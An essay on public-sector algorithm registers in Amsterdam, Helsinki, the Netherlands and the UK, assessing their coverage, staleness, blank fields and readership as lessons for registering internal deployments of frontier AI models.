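# Public algorithm registers and what they teach about registering internal deployments of frontier AI

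## What an algorithm register is and how to judge one

An algorithm register is a structured list, usually public, in which organisations describe the algorithms or AI systems they use. These organisations are mostly government bodies, such as city councils, ministries and benefits agencies. A register is also called an "AI register" or "AI inventory". Each record, or entry, describes one system or one use of a system. All entries follow a schema, which is a set of required fields such as name, purpose and responsible office.

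With a register, the government publishes information without waiting to be asked. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, call this supply-driven transparency. They contrast it with demand-driven transparency, where a citizen files an information request or a judge orders disclosure. That route can be slow. The Spanish non-profit Civio requested the source code of BOSCO, an application that electricity companies use to decide which vulnerable customers get a discount, and in April 2024 a court issued the third refusal. People also have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it, and they can learn that from a register.

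The body that uses a system normally writes the entry. In Britain, central government departments must complete a record for each tool within the scope of the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied a Dutch municipality under a made-up name. A contractor had built one tool there, and the municipal manager responsible for it passed documentation to the algorithm governance staff, who published and maintained the entry. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato point out in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) that no rule requires independent verification of what the deploying body registers.

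### What an entry holds

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena compared the fields of every public register they could find. Almost all give the system's name (69 registers) and some description of what it does (68), and 52 give the office responsible. The other common fields cover the technique behind the system, its status (pilot, in production, discontinued), its data sources, whether the agency built or bought it, a contact, the use of personal data, and the source code. Information about running a system is much easier to find than information about accountability for it. Only nine registers name the outside company that built a system.

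Amsterdam's entry for parking control in the national Dutch Algorithm Register is a fair example. The city limits how many cars can park and enforces the limit with scan cars, whose cameras read the licence plates they pass. The city explains in the entry that an error can happen when both the algorithm and the human controller misread a letter or digit. People then have six weeks to object in writing through a website, where they can see the photograph of the plate with bystanders and other plates made unrecognisable. The city lists three assessments, including a data protection impact assessment. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement parking enforcement* also states that the scan cars collect data on parking demand and types of permit holder, which motorists would be unlikely to guess. Officials last changed the entry on 17 September 2025, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's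 *Municipality of Amsterdam* page.

A motorist who was wrongly fined could use that entry, but it is harder to learn from a register how well such a system works. Rotterdam runs the same kind of tool. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Parking control*, the city classes the risk as low and reports that its impact tests found no residual risks. The Dutch data protection authority is more critical of scan cars in general. IamExpat's *Scan cars issue around 500.000 incorrect parking fines* covers the authority's warning that some Dutch municipalities do not investigate and limit the privacy risks. Both accounts can be honest, since a low risk per scan still leads to many wrong fines when there are a great many scans. But a reader needs the count to see that, and registers hardly ever have a field for it. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena looked for fields on a system's good and bad effects, or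 on who had benefited and who had been harmed, and found no register with either.

### Why governments began publishing them

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, after several years of pressure. New York City had set up a task force in 2017 to document and assess its use of algorithms, according to VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency*. France had gone further in 2016 with a law requiring certain public bodies to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. Civil society groups were asking specifically for registers, and the French cities of Nantes and Antibes were also early adopters, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers*.

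Scandal made the case for algorithm registers more urgent. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of automated risk selection. De Troya and colleagues cite it as the kind of case that showed why people need to see how such systems work. In Chile the push was more bureaucratic, and the transparency council began to look at the question after complaints rose about unanswered requests for information on automated public processes.

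Registers then multiplied. A May 2024 draft for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that joined the OECD in mid-2024, mapped 69 active registers worldwide (available as the OECD's *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector*, 2025). In the final version of November 2024, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena listed 83 registers, 75 of them active. Pénicaud's *Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (2025), a report for the Spanish coalition IA Ciudadana, counted 34 in Europe. Peljto and colleagues place all 34 in the EU, but the count may include a few outside it. La Marea's article on the report, *Un registro de algoritmos, el primer paso para una IA transparente* (2025), gives the same figure for "Europe" and names Britain and Norway among the countries with national registers.

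These totals are a poor measure of how much government AI the public can see. The United States accounts for 37 of the 75 active registers, partly because a December 2020 executive order directed each federal agency to prepare its own inventory. Some registers on the list contain no systems. Publication is also usually not compulsory. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries in which 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only three reported a mandatory register and another ten relied on optional contributions.

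### What registers are for

Governments and their advisers claim four main benefits for registers. The first is public trust; the Dutch interior ministry lists "increasing trust in government" among the goals of its national register. The second is outside scrutiny, since citizens, journalists and supervisors can use the entries to find systems worth questioning. The third is internal order, because an agency must find out what algorithms it has before it can describe them. The fourth is regulation. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a database of high-risk systems, with those for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section.

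A register can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the clearest evidence is Dutch. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors examined that city's register and concluded that it was unclear whom it was meant to inform. In a study that Peljto and colleagues summarise, the researcher Nieuwenhuizen heard from oversight authorities and watchdog groups that the entries were of limited use to them, and found a fundamental rights assessment in only 5% of entries. But the study also found that filling in the entries made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". That register was doing poorly on scrutiny but rather well on internal order, which Peljto and colleagues think is the general pattern.

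Trust and scrutiny can even conflict. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, objected to early enthusiasm for the Amsterdam register, which then had three entries, including one for parking control. The register covered only systems housed by the municipality and left out those that the police, the judiciary or private parties ran in the same city. A resident who read it might well feel reassured, but that reassurance would depend on which systems the register included.

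### Coverage, staleness and use

Three tests make it possible to compare registers with such different aims.

*Coverage* is the percentage of systems belonging in the register that have an entry. If an agency runs 40 systems subject to the rules and describes 10 of them, coverage is 25%, however good the descriptions are.

*Staleness* is the gap between an entry's description of a system and the system as it now runs or, where nobody can observe the system, the time since someone last checked the entry. The date of the last change is an imperfect guide to staleness, because an official who corrects a telephone number resets the date without checking anything else, and an old entry is still accurate if the system has not changed. In the extreme case, the whole register becomes unavailable. Colombia's public dashboard for monitoring its ethical framework for AI went offline in May 2023 because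 the government had not renewed the software licence.

*Use* means who reads the register and what they can do as a result. Page views are weak evidence of this. De Troya and colleagues ran a more thorough test with eight people from a municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. They examined Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Its register entry was complete, covering the datasets, the caseworker's role, the complaints procedure and the legal articles behind the rules. By mapping the system together, the participants identified hazards that the researchers say nobody could have seen from the register alone, including a citizen's inability to contest a wrongful decision. The study was small, but it suggests that a complete entry is not necessarily useful.

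How much each test matters depends on the register's purpose. A regulator looking for dangerous systems needs high coverage most, because an omitted system may be a dangerous one. An agency that wants to manage its own systems better may get most of the benefit even if no outsider reads the register.

### Measuring coverage when nobody has the full list

Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure. The number of entries is public, but calculating a share also requires the number of systems that should be registered. Nobody has a list of those systems, which is much of the reason a register is needed.

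The number of systems missing from a register also depends on what the register is meant to cover. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 treat linear and logistic regression as outside the legal meaning of "AI system" and expert systems as inside it, and concede that no exhaustive list is possible. An unregistered risk score built on regression could therefore count as missing from a register of algorithms but not from a register of AI.

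Researchers fall back on substitutes, of which official audits are potentially the strongest because auditors can often compel an agency to open its files. But auditors may be as concerned with a register's readers as with its completeness, as they were in Rotterdam.

Anyone can use freedom-of-information requests to check a register's coverage. *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025) reports that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sent such requests to the country's ten largest municipalities to ask about their algorithms, and only Nijmegen answered within the statutory four weeks. The requests nearly failed as a way of counting systems, but they did provide evidence about coverage. The group found that the municipalities' own inventories were in poor shape, and a city can hardly register systems it has not inventoried.

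Outsiders also keep registers and estimate how much the official ones cover. Universities, civil society groups and private organisations published 13 of the 83 registers on Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's list. In the Netherlands, the transparency group Open State (2024) estimated that after two years the national register held only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. That figure depends on the group's guess at the total, but coverage would still be low unless the guess were far too high.

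The remaining method is to match separate lists against each other. In 2024 Amsterdam's own register had four systems, two of which also appeared in the national register. If we treat the city's list as a sample, the national register covered half of it. In the other direction, the city's list covered two of the national register's 41 Amsterdam records, about 5%. Four systems are far too few for a firm estimate, and matching cannot reveal a system that officials left off both lists. Matching is also laborious, because one system can go by two names. Das and Guha, who matched lists across several countries, warn against treating any register as a census.

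### Missing fields and blank fields

Even a system with an entry may be poorly described. Information may be missing because the schema has no field for it (a *structural omission*) or because someone left an existing field blank (a *reporting omission*).

Suppose a careful reader would want 20 facts about each system in two hypothetical registers. Register A has fields for five of those facts, and officials always fill in all five. Register B has fields for all 20, and officials fill in half of them.

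| Per entry | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in the schema | 5 | 20 |
| Fields filled in | 5 | 10 |
| Field completion | 100% | 50% |
| Structural omissions | 15 | 0 |
| Reporting omissions | 0 | 10 |

Suppose register A has five required fields and officials fill in all of them, while register B has twenty and officials fill in ten. Field completion, the share of required fields that officials fill in, is 100% for A and 50% for B. But readers of B learn twice as much, and they can see the ten blanks and ask about them, while nothing in A shows readers that information is missing. A needs a new schema, and B needs someone to get officials to fill in the blanks. B's advantage depends on which fields are blank. If officials fill in the harmless fields and skip risks and appeals, the five extra facts may be worth little.

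Das and Guha found complete entries in Argentina's inventory, which has five fields, but 54.9% completion in the American one, which has 21. Omissions are also easy to spot in the Dutch register. On one day in August 2025, six of the ten most recently changed entries had "Field not filled in" under impact assessment, and officials had themselves classified four of those six as "impactful algorithms".

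All of these registers deal with governments. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws often define them by the amount of computation used in training. Internal deployment is the use of such a model for real work inside the company that developed it, before or without public release. Outsiders cannot ask about a system they do not know is running. Citizens had this problem with public algorithms, and the argument for a register of internal deployments starts from the same problem.

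## Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Dutch national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their algorithm registers in September 2020. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen counted five entries in Helsinki, mostly for chatbots that help residents with city services, and three in Amsterdam. Amsterdam's entries were for parking control, software that uses keywords to send complaints about public space to the right department, and a model that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. Cath and Jansen considered the registered uses largely uncontentious. That seems generous to the holiday rental model, because a city could use its score to decide whose home to investigate.

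The two registers still had prominent supporters. Less than a month after the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an editorial in their favour, which Cath and Jansen quote at length. Floridi thought fear of AI was keeping society from using it, and that cities should treat it as one more public utility. In his view, registers would help make AI normal, and cities could easily add more services to them later. He also expected registers to change how cities behave, because officials act differently when somebody might be watching. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) reports that Haataja and colleagues, also writing in 2020, expected gains in transparency, accountability and citizen trust.

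Cath and Jansen replied that journalists and campaigners had been scrutinizing these systems for years, and that this scrutiny had often failed to hold anyone to account. Their main criticism was that neither register covered welfare or law enforcement, where they saw some of the most harmful uses. Dutch campaigners had recently won a court case against a government system for detecting welfare fraud, and the government had revealed very little about how it worked. Cath and Jansen doubted that such a system would have appeared in Amsterdam's register. Even if it had, people in the other cities that tried the system would have learned nothing, which is a good argument for a national register.

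Cath and Jansen also noticed that Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's home page between January and August 2021. One described a system for monitoring whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Its page stayed online for anyone who had the address. Cath and Jansen could not find out why the city had taken it off the list. A city may have good reasons to stop using a system, but the people the system observed may still want to know about it afterwards.

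Amsterdam now publishes mostly in the national register, where it had 41 records in 2024 and 69 by 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

### A national register without a legal duty

According to Compact's *Beyond transparency*, the Dutch government launched the national Algorithm Register in December 2022 with over a hundred algorithms from twelve organisations. The state secretary for digitalisation later placed the launch in early 2022. Rijksoverheid's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, the central government's annual report on its own operations, also later gave a different date, 2024, and so has no figures for earlier years.

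In May 2023 the register still did not work as intended, according to Utrecht University's *Trouw interviews with Iris Muis* (2023). Two months later the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, welcomed the register in its *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023* (2023), but saw scope for legally requiring public organisations to register algorithms, with obligations scaled to risk and a deadline for high-risk algorithms.

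The government has not created that duty. In August 2025 Rijksoverheid (2025) told the Senate that it was exploring the idea. The next month the state secretary, van Marum, wrote to parliament that a legal duty was "(not) yet" opportune (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Van Marum relied instead on agreements between government bodies and on a framework of standards for algorithms that auditors would be able to check. The best argument against this choice is van Marum's own point in the letter that complete and correct registration depends on solid oversight, because it is hard to oversee registration that nobody is required to do. Van Marum did ask the central government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

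The EU's AI Act has its own registration rules for high-risk systems, but the pressure to fill the Dutch register comes from parliament. It has passed several motions asking ministries to add their algorithms, and ministers have promised to do so and given dates. Some ministries now refer to algorithms they "must" publish, although the obligation is political rather than legal.

What they have promised to publish depends on a system of four categories. The finance ministry explains them in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025):

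- Category A is for AI systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act.
- Category B is for "impactful" algorithms, which affect the citizens or organisations concerned.
- Category C is for algorithms that an organisation has some other reason to publish.
- Category D is for algorithms that qualify for an exemption.

These categories matter because the underlying definition is so wide. The government uses the Netherlands Court of Audit's definition of an algorithm, a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when it calculates a solution to a problem or an answer to a question. Nearly every computer program fits that definition. Yet the Central Planning Bureau, which makes economic forecasts, reported no algorithms in any of the four categories and expected none in the coming years. The bureau presumably runs many models, so it must have judged that none of them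 belonged in the register.

Officials at each organisation choose the category, and their choices can be surprising. In April 2026 the Algorithm Register listed as "impactful" a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to approach, a municipality's trial of Microsoft Copilot in its office software, and an analysis of satellite databases that helps prevent radio interference. The decision tree clearly affects someone, but it is harder to see whom the satellite analysis affects.

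On 5 June 2026 the register held 1,450 descriptions, and 513 organisations had joined. It listed 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others (one more in total than the 1,450 reported). More than half of the entries were outside the two categories that parliament had pressed for. The register had more than doubled from 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. The busiest month of the past year was December 2025, just before the ministries' main deadline, when 81 were added. Growth then slowed to about 25 a month in early 2026. According to NL Digital Government, the interior ministry wants 1,600 descriptions in 2026, and at that rate the register would only just reach the target.

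### What the ministries promised and what they registered

All ministries agreed to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Each made its own plan for impactful algorithms. The economic affairs minister set two deadlines in *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025). Every agency would finish its inventory and publish at least one impactful algorithm, if it had any, by the end of 2025. By March 2026, the register would include all algorithms the ministry then considered impactful. The housing minister, Keijzer, aimed for the end of 2026, if staff were available. Ministerie van Defensie called the register valuable but declined to hurry, giving more weight to preparing the armed forces for a possible conflict.

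By their own count, the ministries met the deadline for registering the high-risk category, with nothing left to register in it on 1 January 2026. According to Rijksoverheid figures, they also made progress on registering impactful algorithms.

| Ministries | To register, end of 2024 | Registered in 2025 | To register, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 160 | 123 | 62 |
| Education | 100 | 0 | 10 |
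| Social affairs | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| Justice and asylum | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Economic affairs, climate and agriculture | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Interior and housing | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| Health | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All, including ministries not shown | 312 | 160 | 90 |

The education ministry's figures are odd. The number of impactful algorithms it still had to register fell from 100 at the end of 2024 to ten at the end of 2025, although it registered none that year. Its high-risk backlog fell from six to zero, also without any registrations. Across all ministries, the backlog of impactful algorithms fell by 222, but officials registered only 160, so at least 62 left the backlog some other way. Their high-risk backlog fell from 15 to zero with only eight registrations.

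The totals can fall for innocent reasons. Officials can move an algorithm to a lower category, merge several into one entry, or find that a planned system never went into use. The tax office covered 39 algorithms in 35 entries because it grouped some of them. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid explained that the Inlichtingenbureau, which exchanges data for municipalities, went from 25 impactful algorithms to 16 partly because it had stopped providing a service. For education, though, the annual report gives only the general explanation that totals change because taking inventory is a continuous process. An outsider cannot tell whether 90 algorithms were never impactful or someone reclassified them for convenience.

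The ministries registered 249 impactful algorithms in 2024 and 2025 and still had 90 to go, which would put coverage at roughly 73%. That is far above Open State's estimate of 2%, but Open State tried to include algorithms that nobody had listed, across the whole of government. The 73% covers only algorithms the ministries had found and classified themselves, and it leaves out the police and the independent public bodies. I would trust it as little more than a measure of how far the ministries had worked through their own lists.

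Counting the entries in a register can be a misleading way to measure its coverage. In July 2025 the justice and asylum ministries had 32 algorithms in the Dutch register, and their inventory contained 32 that they had to publish because these were high-risk or impactful. Only 14 algorithms were on both lists, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), so the register covered 44% of those the ministries had to publish. They had published the other 18 voluntarily.

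Cath and Jansen doubted that the most sensitive uses would ever appear in the city registers. The national register does include some sensitive uses. By mid-2025 the customs service had published all 48 of its impactful algorithms, and the police had six entries. The social insurance bank had published both of the algorithms it uses to select cases by risk. But the agency that pays out childcare and other benefits was well behind, with 26 groups of impactful algorithms and only five algorithms published in total. The finance ministry blamed this partly on new development work and scarce staff. Many Dutch readers would look for this agency's entries first because of the childcare benefits affair.

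Some algorithms will stay out of public view. The justice ministry allows exceptions, for example where publication would harm criminal investigations. The organisations concerned then keep internal records and, according to Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), must be able to justify each exemption. This is weaker than a confidential tier of the register, visible only to regulators or other authorised readers, because each organisation keeps its own records.

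### How many municipalities take part

Municipalities have made no collective promise like the ministries', and their participation varies greatly. The dashboard of 5 June 2026 lists 342 municipalities.

| Status | Municipalities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Joined and published | 195 | 57% |
| Joined, nothing published | 89 | 26% |
| Not joined | 58 | 17% |

One of the 195 municipalities, Drimmelen, had no entries, which brings the total without any to 148 (43%). These include Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht, which had joined the register but published nothing. Schiermonnikoog, an island with about a thousand inhabitants, had an entry.

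Municipalities account for roughly 900 of the 1,450 descriptions, and 185 of those come from Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam. Among the other municipalities, the number of entries has little to do with size. Asten, a small municipality in Brabant, had 13 entries, while Eindhoven had six and Breda two. Asten probably took registration more seriously than Eindhoven, since it is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms.

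The number of entries also overstates the number of different systems. Many municipalities buy the same software, and since February 2024 their officials have been able to base their entries on templates written by the suppliers, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). The templates, which cover software that anonymises documents, for example, save work and probably lead to entries that nobody would otherwise have written. But ten municipalities with the same anonymisation tool can add ten entries, and the supplier's text may reveal little about how each of them uses it.

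Local audits provide a small independent check on the register's coverage. Dialogic (2024) found four algorithms in use by or for the municipality of IJsselstein. One improves the flow of cyclists and pedestrians through traffic, one detects payment arrears early, one sets priorities for energy inspections, and one identifies who is liable for local taxes. IJsselstein had not joined the register by June 2026. An earlier audit, Technopolis' *Onderzoek naar algoritmes in het Groene Hart*, examined two algorithms in each of four municipalities in 2022 and 2023. By June 2026 Gouda and Zuidplas had not joined, Waddinxveen had one entry and Bodegraven-Reeuwijk had two.

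Auditors had thus examined twelve algorithms in five municipalities, and those municipalities had three register entries between them. The three entries cover at most 25% of the twelve algorithms, and less if they describe other algorithms. Some of the twelve may no longer be in use. Others may be registered under another organisation's name, since outside bodies help to run several of IJsselstein's algorithms. A regional environmental service handles the energy inspections, for example, and has two entries of its own, but a resident who searched under "IJsselstein" would find nothing.

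IJsselstein's algorithms are simple decision rules, mostly written by the organisations that use them, and Dialogic thought the municipality understood them well. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), the ten largest municipalities also often use simple algorithms, mostly to identify people who may be breaking a rule. The group found that municipalities regularly lacked a legal basis for their algorithms and did not always separate offering help from enforcement. A simple rule for spotting payment arrears could be used for either. Bits of Freedom wants registration to become compulsory.

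### What a "last change" date can prove

Each entry in the public list shows the date and time it was last changed. In April 2026, the ten most recently changed of the 1,424 entries had dates from the 7th to the 16th. To revise every entry once a year, officials would need to change about 35 every nine days. At ten every nine days, revising them all would take three and a half years, and some of the ten were probably new entries, because the register was growing by more than 20 a month. This is a very small sample from one month, but it suggests that officials seldom revise old entries.

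An entry that is seldom revised may still be checked regularly. The economic affairs ministry promised to recheck its entries at least once a year, and an official who finds an entry correct leaves its date unchanged. Recent dates can also be misleading. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, officials changed an entry for online municipal services on 5 November 2025 and an entry for a document scanner one minute later. Other pairs of changes, in April 2026, were three minutes apart. Officials may have prepared these edits carefully beforehand, but it is at least as likely that they were working down a list and making the same small correction to each entry.

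DIAfragma is a system that assembles a single picture of low-income households for a poverty reduction department. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register is marked "in use" and was last changed on 10 September 2024. The entry cannot include any later change to the system, such as a new source of data, and readers cannot tell from the date whether there has been one.

A better way to study staleness, though it takes more work, is to compare old and new copies of the register. Its website has a public archive of daily copies, and anyone can download all the descriptions as a spreadsheet. A researcher could check which fields had changed between two copies a year apart and separate real revisions from punctuation fixes, but would still need help from someone inside the organisation to find out whether a system itself had changed.

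Entries can also have different fields, which makes them harder to compare. The ministry fixed the current schema, Publication Standard 1.0, in December 2023. Officials must use it for new descriptions but may leave earlier ones in the old format, although conversion is recommended and help is available.

Blank fields have not become noticeably rarer. Seven of the ten entries from April 2026 had nothing under impact assessment, compared with six of ten in August 2025. One of the seven was for a high-risk AI system in use, Actonomy's software for matching candidates to jobs. A blank does not prove that nobody did an assessment. In a document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, senators pointed out that some fields are voluntary and asked who would make sure officials filled in the relevant ones for high-risk systems. Still, Bits of Freedom found that municipalities sometimes skipped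 assessments or made them too narrow, so some of the blanks probably do mean that nobody did one.

The government recommends human rights assessments but does not generally require them. In December 2025 van Marum promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether the assessments would become more binding for certain types of algorithm.

### Who reads the entries, and what writing them does

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) is the most thorough study of the people involved with the Dutch register. It draws on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people, some from public organisations that publish entries and some from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that are meant to read them. Nieuwenhuizen found that these intended readers had a low opinion of the entries and that public organisations disclose information selectively.

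Interim results from 2023, based on 20 interviews, help to explain why the readers were dissatisfied. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet reported complaints that the registers lacked regulation, a clear goal, a target audience and oversight. One interviewee recalled that the registers were originally meant to let citizens verify that no unlawful discrimination was taking place, which at least implies what to publish. That aim had since become a general wish for more transparency, and the interviewee could no longer say what information an entry needed. Some respondents even spoke of "deceptive transparency".

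Others were content with less. One interviewee found it useful "to know if algorithms are running at all", because that made it possible to track risks. Even a poor entry can show that an algorithm is running. Ordinary citizens, however, usually need an explanation of why an official refused a particular request, as Compact points out. A general description of the system rarely contains that explanation.

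For the same project, Van Vliet interviewed staff at six Dutch government organisations about how register entries are made and maintained. In the six-step process Van Vliet described, an organisation makes an inventory of its algorithms, classifies the risks, records each algorithm internally, reviews the text, publishes it, and maintains it until the algorithm goes out of use. Organisations differed widely in how much attention they gave to maintenance. Some treated the register as a place to put a finished description, while others used it to manage their algorithms. One respondent complained that the register became "a kind of token gesture" because organisations wanted one but did not provide the means to keep it up to date.

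Yet writing entries also makes civil servants question their own systems, which Nieuwenhuizen calls a potential disciplining effect. Interviewees in 2023 linked it to greater awareness, better decisions and the recognition of risks. The effect resembles Floridi's claim that the chance of someone watching is enough to discipline behavior, but much of the benefit here comes from preparing the entry.

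The evidence for this comes from interviews, which record what people believe the register does. Nobody has compared the algorithms of organisations that publish with those of organisations that do not. Two cases are more concrete. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had published only four algorithms before it set up a task force on registration, which then identified 38. An official at the Dutch competition authority told NL Digital Government that the register had prompted the authority to update and expand its internal list. This account is specific and plausible, even though government websites tend to publish favourable stories about government projects.

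The competition authority describes some of its algorithms to the public only in broad terms, because the companies it supervises could exploit the details. So the register may give the authority's officials a much better overview than before, while a watchdog group reading the same entries still learns rather little.

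## The United Kingdom's algorithmic transparency records

The British register began as a voluntary experiment in November 2021, when the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies could use to describe their algorithmic tools. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), a post on the civil service blog Data in government, set out a plan to start with tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and tools that affect decisions.

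Two pilot records came out in June 2022. One described QCovid, which predicted a person's risk from coronavirus, and the other the software that suggests related pages on the government's website, GOV.UK. According to CDEI's *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022), teams had workshops on the template, and two central government units helped them with a first draft. This was a lot of support for one record, and by March 2024 there were still only seven records.

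On 6 February 2024 the government made the records compulsory for central departments, by policy rather than by statute. In an answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government argued that putting the standard into law too early might stop it from keeping up with the technology. It also admitted that it had no comprehensive view of the automated decision-making tools in use.

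### What a record contains

Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and gives the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a contact. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. It covers the official accountable for the tool, any outside supplier, the process the tool replaced, the alternatives considered, models, data, risks, impact assessments, appeals and the role of staff in decisions.

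This schema is demanding by international standards. It has fields for suppliers, which few registers include, and for how often the organisation uses the tool and how well the model performs. The UK government's guidance illustrates these fields with an imaginary council that allocates about 3,000 school places a year by algorithm. The council counts how often staff override the algorithm and how many appeals succeed. Such figures, which the Dutch parking entries lack, would let a reader estimate how often a tool goes wrong. But organisations choose their own performance measures, so a real record may not include figures this useful.

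Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. A central team then checks that the language is clear and the applicable fields are complete, but does not check whether the tool works as described.

### Which tools and organisations are in scope

A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts directly with the public. The rule applies to pilots as well as tools in full use. The same technique can be in scope in one office and out of scope in another, as these examples from the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) show.

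| Technique | Record required | No record required |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper application forms | Digitising handwritten documents for an archive |
| Chatbot | Answering the public on a website | Answering staff who need IT support |
| Large language model | Summarising consultation responses for officials | Summarising a civil servant's own meetings |
| Facial recognition | Checking a passport applicant's identity | Unlocking a work phone |
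| Statistical model | Choosing patients for the Covid shielding list | Measuring how busy streets are |

Software that reads handwritten application forms is in scope because misreading some applicants' handwriting could harm their chances. This scope is much narrower than the Dutch definition of an algorithm, and it excludes much trivial software as well as most models that inform general policy. For example, a department need not register a model that forecasts demand for a public service, although a bad forecast could leave many people waiting.

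The mandate covers all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, as well as arm's-length bodies (public agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or regularly deal with the public. The government began with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority. Local councils and the police can publish records voluntarily. In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), responsible for the standard, knew of only two police records. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to an information request explained that the police are operationally independent of government and did not have to take part.

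### What departments can withhold

The government based its exemptions on freedom-of-information law. Officials consider what they would release if someone requested a complete record of the tool, and they publish that. If they would withhold a detail, they describe it more broadly or mark the field as exempt and give a reason. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish no record.

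Marking a field as exempt is a good idea, because readers can then tell a deliberate omission from a forgotten one. But a wholly secret tool does not appear in the register at all, and the policy does not require departments to publish even a count of such tools. The government expects such cases to be rare. It also warns departments not to overuse commercial confidentiality, since companies that sell to public bodies should accept this much openness.

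The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has cited the policy in a case before the ICO, Britain's information regulator, pointing out that departments need not publish anything that information law would exempt. That is correct, but the policy takes its exemptions from the law, so it cannot help settle what the law allows.

### From seven records to 136

The mandate had little visible effect at first. Seven records were public in March 2024, and Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) complained that the Home Office and the DWP had never submitted one. According to Computer Weekly, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that month that only eight of 32 organisations in a survey always or usually complied with the standard.

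In August 2024, officials promised that they would soon name tools that campaigners had challenged as secretive and possibly biased. The Guardian reported the promise in an article quoted later in the thread that Stuart opened, *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*. In December, the government published a large batch of records and its policy on scope. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* mentions a tool that helps to route visa applications and another that predicts which companies export goods. The batch also included an internal human resources tool and a writing assistant at the Ministry of Defence. The mandate doesn't seem to require records for these last two, so the total number of records overstates how far departments have complied.

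Ten more records appeared on 28 January 2025, two days before parliament's Public Accounts Committee took evidence on government AI. The total was then 33, of which 18 came from central government. But the new records mostly described tools used by councils, which had no duty to publish. Sutton Council, for instance, uses sensors on fridges, kettles and doors to detect when a vulnerable resident misses a meal. West Berkshire's tool rejects ineligible requests for a bigger rubbish bin. PublicTechnology asked the minister for AI, Feryal Clark, whether DSIT was having to push departments to comply (*The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios*, 2025). Clark replied, "I would not say there is a push", and described great excitement across government.

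In its report of 26 March 2025, the committee cited the total of 33 records and warned that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. The number of records was already growing faster by then. There were 59 in early May, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and the Government Digital Service, the part of DSIT that now runs the standard, says the total passed 70 that same month. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, gives 125 by April 2026. The latest count, from August 2026, is 136 records from 73 public bodies, and comes from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, which collected every record on GOV.UK.

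The register thus grew by about nine records a month between January and May 2025, five a month over the following year, and three a month after that. The fastest growth came after the government defined the scope, which it did ten months after announcing the mandate, perhaps because departments needed to know which tools counted. The committee's inquiry fell in the same period and probably helped, but departments must have been preparing many of the records before it took evidence. The later slowdown could mean that departments had worked through their backlog or lost interest.

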